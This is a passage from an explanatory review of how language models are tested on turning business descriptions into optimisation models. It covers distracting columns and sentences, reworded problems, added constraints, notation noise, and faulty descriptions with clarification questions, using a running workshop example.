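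| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 → 19.5 | 28.0 → 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.5 → 10.0 | 24.0 → 14.3 |

All six scores still fell when the irrelevant columns were present, so at least part of the harm was in the formulation. The columns may also have harmed some language models' forecasts. In the subset, GPT-4o's share of exactly correct single forecasts fell from 61.1% to 40.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 53.3% to 51.1%.

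### Columns that resemble the right one

Liu and colleagues first added irrelevant attributes that made little difference to scores. Scores fell only when they added attributes closer in meaning to the needed data. In the workshop's table, this would be the difference between adding a product's colour code and adding its list price. They conclude that noise alone does not explain the loss, and that language models have trouble choosing between related pieces of information. This is the most useful finding for somebody designing a test, but the size of the contrast is unknown because they give no scores for the first attempt.

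Their analysis of failed code gives some support. An *undefined-entity error* occurs when a formulation uses a set, parameter or variable that it never declared or gave a value. With two similar columns for working time, a language model might write this:

```
param standard_hours {PRODUCTS};
subject to labour:
  sum {p in PRODUCTS} labour_hours[p] * make[p] <= hours_available;
```

The code declares `standard_hours` but uses `labour_hours`, so AMPL stops. In the derivation setting, undefined entities made up 36.3% of execution errors without the irrelevant columns and 47.6% with them. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that similar columns make it harder to match the names in the optimisation model to the data.

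Despite this rise, the share of derivation formulations that ran barely changed across all systems, from 42% without the irrelevant columns to 43% with them. Syntax errors became less common, so the kinds of error changed more than the number of failures. The share of formulations with exactly the right optimal value rose slightly in all four settings, for example from 22% to 25% with separate data. Yet in the subset, the thirteen systems' average execution score with separate data fell from about 35 to 31.

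Both can be true, because the execution score also gives credit for near misses and the exact share does not. But the pooled figures include Gemini 2.5 Pro's suspicious zeros, and there are no counts of individual problems that turned from right to wrong. The full benchmark gives good evidence that similar columns lower the execution score of the three language models tested on it, but it is less clear whether they also reduce the number of fully correct answers.

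Code that uses the wrong column still runs, whereas an undefined entity produces an error message. If a system uses the machine hours in place of the labour hours, the solver recommends 50 chairs for a profit of 1,500. This plan is feasible but earns 1,100 less than the best one. If the system instead uses list prices as profits, the solver returns an inflated profit of 6,300 but still recommends the right plan. A tester should therefore record which column a formulation used, as well as whether the code ran and what value it returned.

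### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Researchers had already tested models on school arithmetic by adding one irrelevant sentence to a problem and checking whether the answer changed. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and inserted a sentence just before the question. In a problem about Jeanne buying tickets for fairground rides, for example, the sentence could mention how far her neighbour travels to the bus station or give somebody's shoe size.

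They built the sentences from templates so that they could vary the topic, the person mentioned and the size of the number independently. They also checked by hand that no sentence changed the answer. With step-by-step prompting, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Its accuracy depended on the sentence:

| Feature of the added sentence | Harder version | Easier version |
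|---|---|---|
| Topic | Same as the problem's: 63.1% | Different: 80.7% |
| Person | Linked to someone in the problem: 68.3% | Unconnected: 76.6% |
| Size of the number | Within a factor of ten of another figure: 70.2% | Much larger or smaller: 74.6% |

The topic of the added sentence mattered most, which fits the finding about similar columns in NLData2Opt. Shi and colleagues also found that the language model solved 6 of the 100 problems no matter which of their sentences was added. A test with one sentence per problem would have missed most of this fragility. Telling the language model it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the majority answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

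*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tested models on problems containing an irrelevant clause that seems to call for a calculation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy was 63.1% on problems with such a clause, compared with 94.9% on similar problems without one. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the figures were 77.4% and 92.7%. In other failures, models treated any mention of a discount as a multiplication, whatever the context.

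Both studies used sentences that usually contained numbers, so neither could separate the effect of the number from that of the words. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, tried to do this with GSM8K problems and thirteen language models. They inserted unrelated sentences with or without numbers and increased the amount in five steps. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of a small language model specialised in maths and of OpenAI's o3:

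| Sentences added | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with numbers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without | o3, with numbers | o3, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.09 | 94.09 | 97.41 | 97.41 |
| One | 84.46 | 94.01 | 95.74 | 97.04 |
| Two | 83.40 | 93.78 | 95.22 | 96.89 |
| Three | 78.17 | 92.57 | 95.15 | 96.82 |
| As many as the problem has | 77.26 | 92.27 | 94.39 | 96.82 |
| Twice as many | 67.32 | 90.21 | 93.93 | 96.74 |

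Irrelevant sentences with numbers lowered every language model's score more than those without, and the gap was largest for the small models. Even o3 lost 3.5 points when given the most numbers, compared with 0.7 when the sentences contained none. On AIME25, a set of hard competition problems, o3 lost 8 points with numbers and 4 without.

However, numbers may not be the only cause. Sun and colleagues took the sentences with numbers from other GSM8K problems and those without numbers from a list of 20 general facts written with GPT-4's help. A sentence from another word problem is about people, purchases and quantities, so it also reads more like part of the task than a general fact does. Some of the added sentences came after the question. In one printed example, o3 correctly calculated the number of ruined castles, then totalled somebody's instalment payments. To isolate the effect of the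 number, a tester could write pairs such as "The building has 14 windows" and "The building has many windows".

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *DAGGER*, kept the distractors' relevance more nearly constant by tying each one to a person, object or event already in the problem. They altered Bangla word problems in three ways, and a mathematically trained native speaker checked the altered problems. The range of error rates covers the groups of language models they tested.

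| Kind of distractor | Workshop equivalent | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of object, but someone else's | "The workshop next door earns 45 on each chair." | 46–94% |
| Another property of the same object | "Each chair weighs 6 kilograms." | 24–81% |
| An event with no effect | "The manager ordered 30 more units of wood, then cancelled." | 27–86% |

Irrelevant figures about the same kind of object lowered scores the most. Reasoning reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. Two Qwen 3 reasoning models lost between 14 and 20 points, compared with up to 41 for models without reasoning, and wrote about five times as much text. All these models were small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, so current large models would probably lose less.

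In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a small Qwen 3 reasoning model gave more attention to the distractor's words when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. Attention is the weight that the network gives to each part of the input as it produces the next word. This pattern suggests that the model was using the irrelevant information, but it does not prove that the extra attention caused the mistakes. A model may also attend to a distractor to rule it out.

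### From arithmetic to optimisation

The arithmetic studies and NLData2Opt agree that resemblance matters, and this probably carries over to irrelevant sentences in optimisation problems. The percentages do not carry over, because a stray figure can do more things to an optimisation model. An arithmetic problem asks for one number, and a stray figure usually enters the calculation of that number or stays out of it. Suppose the workshop's manager mentions that last month's deliveries came to 60 pieces. A confused system could use the 60 in several places:

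| Where the 60 ends up | Tables, chairs | Profit the solver reports | What the plan really earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on labour hours, in place of 100 | 0, 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Limit on all pieces | 40, 20 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Limit on chairs | 20, 60 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Earnings per table, in place of 40 | 50, 0 or 20, 60 | 3,000 | 2,000 or 2,600 |
| Earnings per chair, in place of 30 | 0, 80 | 4,800 | 2,400 |

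A linear program with n variables and m constraints has n coefficients in the objective, mn coefficients in the constraints, m constraint limits and up to 2n lower and upper bounds on the variables. A system could therefore wrongly insert an irrelevant figure in 12 places in the workshop problem, and in 85 for a factory with ten products and five resources, not counting any new constraints it might invent.

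Deciding what to leave out is also harder in an optimisation problem than in an arithmetic one. In an arithmetic problem, the solver can work backwards from the question to the quantities it needs. The number of kiwis depends on how many Oliver picked each day, not on their size. Al Nazi and colleagues used this idea to build a system that labels each quantity as relevant or as a distractor, then calculates only what the final answer depends on. With training, this reduced the number of points a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model lost to distractors from about 23 to between 12 and 14.

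The same shortcut fails for the workshop. Working back from the question of how to earn the most leads to the earnings on tables and chairs, but not to the supply of wood. A system that kept only the figures needed to calculate the profit would drop both limits and leave the profit unbounded. The system has to decide whether each figure restricts the plan, and the question at the end of the text often doesn't help. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information could therefore backfire by encouraging a system to drop a real constraint. A tester who tries such an instruction should also use it on the original problems and check for missing constraints there too.

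This does not prove that optimisation problems are the more fragile of the two. The solver does the arithmetic, which removes one source of error, and a spurious limit often leaves the best plan unchanged, as the limit of 60 chairs does. Nobody appears to have tested the same language models with comparable distractors in both kinds of task.

NLData2Opt has no version with irrelevant figures in the text. A tester could fill this gap by writing four versions of a problem. Two would add an irrelevant figure that closely resembles the relevant ones, such as last season's earnings, with one version putting it in a sentence and the other in a data column. The other two would do the same with an unrelated figure, such as the number of windows. Comparing all four with the original would show whether the figure's meaning or its location does more harm, and whether the figure that resembles the relevant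 ones is equally harmful in both places.

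## Testing with rewording, shifted objectives and added constraints

In OPT-Engine, their benchmark of generated problems, Chen and colleagues altered descriptions in three ways other than adding distractors: they made the wording harder, added a constant to the objective, and added a few simple constraints. Only the added constraints lowered accuracy. The result for rewording seems to conflict with that of Pellegrino and Mauro, who found that language models often failed when a familiar problem was given a new setting.

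### The three tests

These tests used three of OPT-Engine's ten types of problem. In the travelling salesman problem, a driver looks for the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. In the knapsack problem, a hiker decides what to pack. In the inventory problem, a planner decides how much to order each day to minimise the total cost of ordering, storage and shortages. The program generated ten problems of each type at every level of difficulty. Harder levels have, for example, more cities or items.

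DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 worked on the problems either by writing code for the Gurobi solver or by working out the answer in text without a solver. Only the first method produces an optimisation model that a solver can process. Some of the Gurobi code failed even on unaltered problems, as the last two rows show.

| | Travelling salesman | Knapsack | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the objective | 10 km extra on any route | One bonus for packing anything at all | A fixed operating cost |
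| Added constraints | No road between cities 0 and 1; exactly one of the roads 1–2 and 2–3 | Exactly one of items 1 and 2; 2 kg less capacity with item 3 | A maximum order on one day; a minimum stock on another |
| Code that ran, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4% | 100.0% | 88.8% |
| Code that ran, GPT-5.1 | 83.1% | 99.6% | 92.5% |

Chen and colleagues chart the accuracies for the three tests but don't give the values. For all three types of problem, they describe DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy as stable under harder wording and the effect of the constant as negligible. The added constraints lowered its accuracy significantly on all three types, with and without a solver. For GPT-5.1, they comment only on the added constraints, which again lowered accuracy on every type.

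With ten problems per level, a stable score at one level is weak evidence. Even if a model solves ten problems and still solves all ten after an edit, the true rate at which such edits cause failures could be as high as 26% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the same happened at eight levels, the 80 problems together would lower that limit to about 4%, so the pattern across levels is more convincing than any single point in the charts.

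### Harder wording

Chen and colleagues measured the difficulty of a text by its *perplexity*, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. The language model goes through the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

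Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a two-token text with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The language model's average uncertainty is then the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens.

For each type of problem, they wrote a plain description and two harder ones. They print the three versions of a travelling salesman problem with four cities:

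| Level | Perplexity | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13.2 | A delivery service needs the "shortest possible route" |
| Moderate | 18.2 | A planner needs a "minimum-length cyclic route", and distances are "deterministic and symmetric" |
| Hard | 22.6 | "a canonical TSP instance" that calls for a "shortest Hamiltonian tour" |

All three versions list the same six distances. Four cities allow only three different routes, with lengths of 387.5, 414.3 and 469.6 km, so the correct answer is 387.5 km in every version. Keeping the figures the same is good practice because only the wording can then explain a difference in accuracy.

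The hard version is mainly hard for people outside operations research. TSP is the usual abbreviation for the travelling salesman problem, so the text with the highest perplexity also names the textbook problem it describes. This version may be the easiest of the three for a language model that knows the textbook formulation. Because the edit made the problem easier to recognise as well as making the text less predictable, better recognition could have hidden a drop in performance caused by the less predictable text.

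Perplexity does not measure ambiguity either. "Hamiltonian" is a rare word with an exact meaning, while Pellegrino and Mauro's phrase "a certain number of different knapsacks" is vague even though its words are common. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues list linguistic ambiguity among the things they investigate with the wording test, but none of the three printed texts is ambiguous. The test supports the narrower claim that technical vocabulary did little harm when the text still stated the problem exactly.

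### A constant in the objective

In the second test, Chen and colleagues replaced an objective f(x) with f(x) + K, where K does not depend on the decision variables. As with the workshop's rent, the best solution stays the same and only its value changes. In the four-city example, the extra 10 km raises the shortest total from 387.5 to 397.5 km.

Answer matching marks a system wrong if it leaves out the 10 km here, because the error is far above the tolerance of one part in a thousand. High accuracy therefore shows that the language models used the extra sentence correctly. A good score on a paraphrase is less informative, because a system could earn it by recognising the problem and ignoring the new words.

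The knapsack edit is slightly different because the hiker gets the bonus only for packing at least one item. A strictly correct optimisation model needs a yes-or-no variable that is 0 when the knapsack is empty. A system that omits this variable and always adds the bonus will still get the correct optimal value as long as something valuable fits.

Adding a constant is about the mildest change to an objective, since a system can formulate the original problem and add K at the end. The slides by Chen and colleagues also mention nonlinear changes, but the results they describe are for the constant. These results don't show that language models can handle changes that affect which plan is best, such as a bonus for each pair of items that work together.

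### A few real constraints

The third test can be illustrated with the hiker and some invented figures. The knapsack holds 10 kg.

| Item | Weight (kg) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tent | 6 | 60 |
| 2. Rope | 3 | 20 |
| 3. Stove | 4 | 45 |
| 4. Camera | 3 | 28 |

Let xᵢ be 1 if the hiker packs item i and 0 otherwise. The weight limit is

6x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₃ + 3x₄ ≤ 10

and the best choice is the tent and the stove, worth 105. Now add one of the sentences from OPT-Engine: if the hiker selects item 3, the capacity falls by 2 kg. The limit becomes

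6x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₃ + 3x₄ ≤ 10 − 2x₃

Moving the last term to the left gives 6x₃ instead of 4x₃, so the stove in effect weighs 6 kg. The tent and the stove no longer fit together, and the best choice is the tent and the camera, worth 88. The mathematics has hardly changed, but a system can misread the sentence in several ways:

| What the system writes | Items packed | Value reported | Answer matching |
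|---|---|---|---|
| The correct limit | Tent, camera | 88 | Pass |
| The old limit of 10 kg | Tent, stove | 105 | Fail |
| A limit of 8 kg in all cases | Stove, camera | 73 | Fail |
| A ban on the stove | Tent, camera | 88 | Pass |

The ban on the stove is wrong but passes because the best plan doesn't use the stove. A model could also ignore the other sentence in OPT-Engine's knapsack edit, which requires exactly one of items 1 and 2, without lowering its score, because the best plan already includes the tent and not the rope.

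The printed four-city example has the same weakness. If cities A to D are numbered 0 to 3, the shortest route goes from 0 to 2, 1, 3 and back to 0. It already avoids the road between 0 and 1 and uses exactly one of the two other roads named in the edit, so a system that ignored both constraints would still get 387.5 km. As with distractors, testers should choose figures that make each mistake change the optimal value.

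These constraints change the correct feasible region, as the showroom limit does in the workshop problem, so the third test measures whether systems can read new requirements rather than whether they ignore distractors. A system that ignored every added sentence would score perfectly on distractors but fail this test, while one that turned every added sentence into a constraint would do the opposite.

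For this reason, it helps to test both kinds of sentence on the same problems. The sentence about capacity could have a counterpart such as "This year's stove is 2 kg lighter than last year's", which is about the same item and contains the same number but adds no requirement. If a system writes a constraint for 90% of the real requirements and 40% of the distractors, the 50-point gap shows how well it distinguishes them. If an instruction to ignore irrelevant text lowers both rates by 20 points, the system writes fewer constraints but is no better at telling which ones the problem needs.

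### Why added constraints lowered accuracy

Chen and colleagues inspected failures and found formulation errors such as omitted constraints. They suggest that language models rely on patterns from familiar textbook problems and struggle when a description departs from them. This is plausible because the added constraints apply to particular items, roads or days, whereas textbook formulations usually apply the same rule to every item, road or day.

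But adding constraints of any kind is likely to lower accuracy somewhat, because the model has more to get right. If a language model formulated each constraint correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, two extra constraints would make about 10% of its correct answers wrong (0.95² ≈ 0.90). To check whether unfamiliarity also matters, a tester could take another copy of each problem and add the same number of ordinary constraints, such as limits on the volume and cost of what the hiker packs. A larger fall with the unusual constraints would support the explanation based on familiar patterns.

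Chen and colleagues also write that adding even one simple constraint causes a substantial drop in performance. However, most of the edits they print add two constraints. The exception is the inventory problem for GPT-5.1, which adds only a minimum stock requirement.

Some formulations may also have failed for reasons unrelated to the language models' ability to read constraints. The printed travelling salesman problem labels the cities with letters, while the printed constraints refer to them by number, so a language model that received both would have had to guess which number meant which city. In the standard formulation given for this problem, xᵢⱼ records a trip from city i to city j, so the printed reference formula x₀₁ = 0 bans the trip from city 0 to city 1 but not the trip back, although the text says there is no road between them. If the reference code also bans only one direction,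 some reference answers could be wrong, and correct formulations would be marked as failures.

### Noise in the notation

A test of surface form alone should change only how each mathematical statement is written. *LinearizeLLM* (Kandora, Zeller and colleagues, 2025) ran such a test on problems written in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. The system replaces nonlinear expressions with linear ones that give the same optimum. To minimise |x − y|, for example, it can minimise a new variable z under the constraints z ≥ x − y and z ≥ y − x. The input already states the objective and constraints as formulas, so the system does not have to decide whether a sentence is a requirement.

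They defined five levels of noise, shown here with the workshop problem:

| Level | Change | Workshop example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | `\max 40x + 30y` |
| L1 | Irregular spaces and line breaks | `\max   40 x+30   y` |
| L2 | New abbreviations, rewritten operators, long expressions split up | `\def\tbl{x} max 40\tbl + 30y` |
| L3 | Constraints and terms in a different order, different notation for indices | `\max 30y + 40x` |
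| L4 | All of these together | `\def\tbl{x} max   30 y+40\tbl` |

Kandora and colleagues grouped the problems by how deeply their nonlinear expressions were nested. A product inside a square root, for example, has a depth of 2. They drew five problems at random from each of three groups (depth 1, depth 2, and 3 or more) and ran each three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A run counted as a success if it had no errors along the way and reached the original optimal value.

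Irregular formatting and reordering made little difference in any group. The abbreviations and rewritten operators of L2 lowered success the most, to 33% (5 of 15 runs) at depth 2. On the clean versions of all the benchmark's depth-2 problems, the system succeeded in 66.7% of runs.

Kandora and colleagues conclude that this kind of rewriting is the main weakness. Yet L4 includes all the changes in L2, and success under L4 returned close to the clean level at depth 1 and at depths of 3 or more. Each group has five problems, so a single problem accounts for 20 percentage points, and chance could explain much of this pattern. The stability under L1 and L3 is equally uncertain, although it appeared in all three groups and agrees with OPT-Engine's wording test, in which the descriptions stated the problem just as exactly at every level.

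### Why the results on rewording differ

In the constraint programming study by Pellegrino and Mauro, the number of correct formulations fell from 30 of 33 to 22 in new settings, and to 10 with distractors. OPT-Engine's harder wording caused no clear loss. The two studies differ in at least five ways that could explain this:

| Difference | OPT-Engine's wording test | Constraint programming study |
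|---|---|---|
| Language models | DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 | GPT-4, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Familiar problem type | Still recognisable, sometimes named | Often hidden by the new setting |
| Added words | Describe the data or the task | Often suggest a goal or a limit |
| Target language | Python code for Gurobi | MiniZinc |
| Scoring | Optimal value | Judgement by hand |

The effect of the added words is the easiest to isolate. "Deterministic and symmetric" describes the distances between cities, while "as interdisciplinary as possible" describes the kind of plan somebody wants. When Pellegrino and Mauro added distractors to the new settings but kept the same language models, target language and scoring, 12 more formulations became incorrect. Words that suggest a requirement can therefore lower accuracy on their own. They cannot explain the eight formulations that had already become incorrect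 in the new settings, before the distractors were added.

In both studies, the language models coped with many changes of wording but had trouble deciding which constraints a text calls for. In the constraint programming study they often added constraints that were not in the reference, and in OPT-Engine they left out constraints that the text stated plainly.

Some of the difference comes from how the formulations were scored. Five were wrong only because they added an objective to Sudoku or the park problem, and they could have passed a check of the resulting plan. Most of the eight failures in new settings were more serious, such as the single total for all the knapsacks and GPT-4's assumption that the paintings in the gallery problem were square.

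Answer matching would catch some of these mistakes only if the problem used suitable numbers. In the signal beacon problem, all distances between pairs of beacons must differ and the line of beacons should be as short as possible. GPT-4 required only the distances between neighbours to differ. This formulation gives the correct length of 6 with four beacons, but 10 instead of 11 with five. Rescoring the outputs could therefore reduce the measured loss without removing it.

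Duchnowski and colleagues found that new settings can also hurt performance in tests that use Python code instead of MiniZinc. But a new setting also changes the phrases that state the constraints, so those results cannot show whether the model failed to recognise the problem or misread an unclear phrase. OPT-Engine includes a step that rewrites problems in new settings, but the wording test used fixed descriptions.

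The effect of the target language is harder to assess. Pellegrino and Mauro note that language models have little constraint programming code to learn from. The models may therefore rely more on memorised formulations in MiniZinc than in Python, and their accuracy may fall further when the wording changes. MiniZinc syntax errors would not explain a larger drop, because they did not count against correctness.

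The two studies have no language model in common, so progress between versions could account for much of the remaining difference. Pellegrino and Mauro left out GPT-5 because they could not set its temperature to 0, which they wanted for reproducible answers. OPT-Engine used a temperature of 0.5. Capability may well matter, since Duchnowski and colleagues found no systematic fall for DeepSeek-R1 in everyday settings. However, the model still lost two of its ten correct formulations in the new settings of the constraint programming study.

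### Separating the remaining explanations

Testers could settle part of this with existing material. Pellegrino and Mauro have published their prompts, altered descriptions and outputs, and Chen and colleagues have released their code and data. Testers could take those of the 99 published formulations that can be made to run and rescore them by checking the plans they produce. This would show how much of the loss depends on judging the formulations by hand. Giving the same 33 descriptions to DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 would show how much depends on which language models are used.

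A tester would need new texts to separate the effects of recognisability, suggestive words and target language. A travelling salesman problem could appear once as a delivery route and once as a paint factory that must make every colour once and return to the first, with cleaning times in place of distances. Each setting would have three versions: one with nothing added, one with a neutral sentence ("The factory stands beside a railway"), and one with a misleading sentence ("Last year's manager always made the lighter colours first"). The sentences for the delivery route would be adapted to that setting. The tester would ask for each version in both Gurobi code and MiniZinc, which makes 12 combinations for each problem and language model.

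With 40 problems, this gives 480 formulations per language model. The tester can score each formulation by both its optimal value and its constraints, and so compare the two scoring methods without further runs. The tester should vary names and technical terms separately from the setting, for example by adding "This is a travelling salesman problem" to half of the texts in each setting. If that sentence restores the accuracy lost in the paint factory setting, failure to recognise the problem probably caused the loss. If accuracy stays low, the tester should look for unclear phrases in the new text.

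The misleading sentence might also cause more errors in the paint factory problem than in the delivery route problem. That would mean unfamiliar settings make language models more susceptible to distractors, a possibility the constraint programming study did not settle. As in the other tests, each combination needs several differently worded texts.

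## Handling descriptions that are wrong or incomplete

The tests so far assumed that the description states the problem the client wants solved, but clients can misremember figures or forget to mention a limit. If the workshop's manager writes that 90 hours of labour are available when there are 100, a faithful formulation of the description leads to a plan of 10 tables and 70 chairs. That plan earns 2,500, which is 100 less than the best one.

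A formulation system can check the description for errors and omissions before it starts formulating, and ask the client about any it finds. It can also check the finished optimisation model against the description, but this finds errors in the model rather than in the description.

### Descriptions with inserted errors

*The First Step of Decision Making* presents a test with faulty descriptions, together with AMAO, a system that tries to correct a description before formulating the problem. The researchers took problems from NL4Opt, NLP4LP and the complex part of Mamo, and had a language model rewrite each one three times in the voice of someone who knows it imperfectly. This produced 2,049 descriptions, of which they kept 414, based on 138 problems, for testing.

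Each rewrite combines a kind of speaker, wording that signals uncertainty, and errors in the problem itself. There are nine kinds of speaker, eight kinds of wording and eight kinds of error:

| Error | A speaker who might make it | Workshop example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | Someone with a poor memory | "We have around 90 hours of labour, if I remember right." |
| Reversed limit | Someone passing on a message | "I was told we have to use at least 80 units of wood." |
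| Missing limit | Someone careless | "There may be a limit on materials too, I forget." |
| Partial view | Someone who sees one department | "I only keep track of the tables." |
| Goal confused with a rule | A beginner | "Profit must reach 2,000, or maybe that's the aim." |
| Rule confused with a preference | A manager unsure of the policy | "We'd rather not go over 100 hours." |
| Wrong unit or period | Someone who mixes up units | "A chair takes 1 day, or was it an hour?" |
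| Decision confused with a fixed input | A beginner | "I think the number of chairs is already set." |

The other two speakers are an ambitious planner who exaggerates targets and a cautious controller who tightens limits. All nine make honest mistakes, which matters to anyone using these texts as a substitute for planted text.

The generator was meant to insert three errors into each description. A later check of the test set found 1,128 distinct errors instead of the planned 1,242, because some edits had changed nothing or repeated another error. People with a background in operations research reviewed samples of the descriptions, and a language model and fixed rules screened all of them.

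In a first experiment, GPT-5.1 received one, two or three faulty descriptions of the same problem and had to reconcile them before formulating it. The paper charts the results without giving the values, but accuracy was highest with three descriptions and dropped substantially with fewer. This makes sense if the descriptions contain different errors. If two of three descriptions give 100 hours and the third gives 90, then 100 is probably right. When there are only two descriptions and they disagree, there is no majority to follow, and a single description can't be checked against another.

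Figures are available for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which solved these percentages of the problems:

| | Clean description | Faulty description, formulated as given | Faulty description, corrected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 88.7 | 31.2 | 45.4 |
| NLP4LP | 83.5 | 30.6 | 41.0 |
| Mamo, complex | 58.4 | 39.9 | 49.4 |

The clean scores are for the original benchmarks, so the columns may not cover exactly the same problems, but the losses are far too large to be explained by that difference. AMAO's correction step recovered about a quarter of the loss on NL4Opt, a fifth on NLP4LP and half on Mamo. It did no measurable harm on clean descriptions, where scores with and without it differed by at most 0.4 points.

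These scores come from matching answers to within 1%, ten times the tolerance Chen and colleagues used, so a formulation with 98 hours of labour instead of 100 would pass.

### Errors the text can correct and errors it cannot

An error is *recoverable* if the text, together with facts that must hold for any problem of that kind, allows only one correction. It is *unrecoverable* if several corrections fit or if the text lacks a necessary fact.

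Finding an error and correcting it are separate abilities. Suppose the manager writes, "We have around 90 hours of labour, if I remember right. Employees work 60 hours and apprentices 40, and nobody else works here." The second sentence shows that the total is 100, so the error is recoverable. If the manager writes only the first sentence, the error is unrecoverable, because a careful reader will notice that the figure is doubtful but cannot work out the right one.

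Of the 1,128 errors in the test set, 533 are recoverable. But a single unrecoverable error makes a description insufficient, so only 91 of the 414 descriptions contain all the information needed to correct them. The share is 43% for the Mamo descriptions and 12–13% for the other two collections, which may be why accuracy fell least on Mamo. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these labels in three passes, so some borderline cases are probably mislabelled.

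AMAO's correction step rewrites the description using the expressions of doubt, the context and the usual relationships between the parts of an optimisation model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AMAO solved 45.1% of the faulty test descriptions overall, compared with 35.7% for the best of seven other methods using the same language model. With GPT-5.1, it solved 37.1%.

The researchers also trained smaller language models for this step, adding separate sets of weights for variables, parameters, objectives and constraints. Training raised the share of problems that AMAO solved with Qwen3-32B from 32.5% to 60.4%. The training and test sets share no source problems, but the same generator produced the errors in both, so some of this gain may come from learning patterns in its errors.

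The next table separates the two kinds of error. A description counts as sufficient if all its errors are recoverable.

| | Recoverable errors corrected | Unrecoverable errors corrected | Sufficient descriptions solved | Insufficient descriptions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, step-by-step prompt | 46.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 31.9% |
| AMAO with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.7% | 61.1% | 75.5% | 36.5% |
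| AMAO with trained Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 53.4% |

A system can correct 80% of the unrecoverable errors, which is surprising because by definition the text does not determine the correction. Some corrections are easy to guess, since a reversed limit has only one other direction and somebody who says "around 90" may well mean 100. The language models may also have memorised the original problems. A real client's figures are not in any benchmark, so the success rate would probably be lower in practice. The paper warns that a correction can match the reference without any support in the text.

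The trained language models can correct errors even when the description expresses no doubt about them. When the researchers removed the expressions of doubt but kept the errors, Qwen3-8B still corrected 73% of the errors, down from 79%. When they attached the doubt to correct statements instead, it corrected 74%. None of the eight error types is a distractor, so the test does not show whether AMAO would remove irrelevant sentences or turn them into requirements.

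### Asking the client for the missing facts

AMAO has a second stage for unrecoverable errors, in which GPT-5.5 first reads the original description and decides whether it contains enough information. The model asked for clarification on 286 of the 323 insufficient descriptions and on 34 of the 91 sufficient ones. It accepted the other 94, but 37 of those were insufficient. On NLP4LP, 19 of the 26 descriptions it accepted were insufficient. Compared with always asking, this step avoided 94 conversations but missed 37 gaps, so it is the worse choice if a wrong plan does much more harm than an unnecessary question.

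A repair agent, also based on GPT-5.5, then asks questions for up to five rounds. It tracks whether the answers support each fact, and it must cite an answer for every edit. A simulated user answered in six different ways for each of the 323 insufficient descriptions:

| Feedback condition | Workshop example | Fully repaired, out of 323 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | "The current rota adds up to 100 hours." | 296 |
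| Partial | An incomplete rota, then the full one | 295 |
| Uncertain | "I remember 90", then the current rota | 296 |
| Wrongly retrieved record | Last year's rota, then the current one | 291 |
| Conflicting records | Two rotas with different totals, then which one applies | 287 |
| Information unavailable | "Nobody kept the rota." | None; the agent referred all 323 to a person |

Outdated and conflicting records did little harm, but the simulated user always supplied the correct record when the agent asked again. Nobody tested a user who keeps presenting last year's rota as the current one. The agent also received prepared questions matched to the gaps reported in the first step, so it did not have to think of them itself. GPT-5.5 also judged the repairs. Five repeats on a smaller set of tasks gave success rates between 87% and 99%.

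Most failures occurred because the agent damaged other parts of the description. Of the 134 completed repairs that failed, 97 contained a new error and 75 had lost correct content, with some overlap. When the researchers removed the instructions to preserve correct content, the agent still supplied over 99% of the missing facts but fully repaired only 84% of the descriptions. In the workshop example, the agent might correct the labour figure but lose the wood limit.

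The researchers estimate that clarification would raise the share of test descriptions that AMAO solves with Qwen3-8B from 47.1% to 73.2%. On NL4Opt, the share would rise to 89.1%, about the level that DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached on clean descriptions. They calculated these figures by combining saved results from the separate stages, assuming that users give complete, truthful answers and that unnecessary questions never change the result.

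### Noticing what is missing

In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether systems can think of the right questions themselves. Their benchmark, OR-Clarify, has 100 planning tasks. They split each complete task into single facts, left the business setting and the figures visible, and hid about half of the eligible facts about the objective, constraints and assumptions.

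A fact was eligible only if the visible text did not already settle it. In the workshop example, "100 hours of labour are available" implies an upper limit, so no question is needed. "Customers have ordered 30 tables" does not make clear whether the workshop must fill the whole order. If it must, its best plan is 30 tables and 40 chairs for 2,400. If it may turn some customers away, the best plan is still 20 tables and 60 chairs for 2,600. Ge and colleagues call a description complete when every plausible way of filling its gaps leads to the same structure of objective, variables and constraints.

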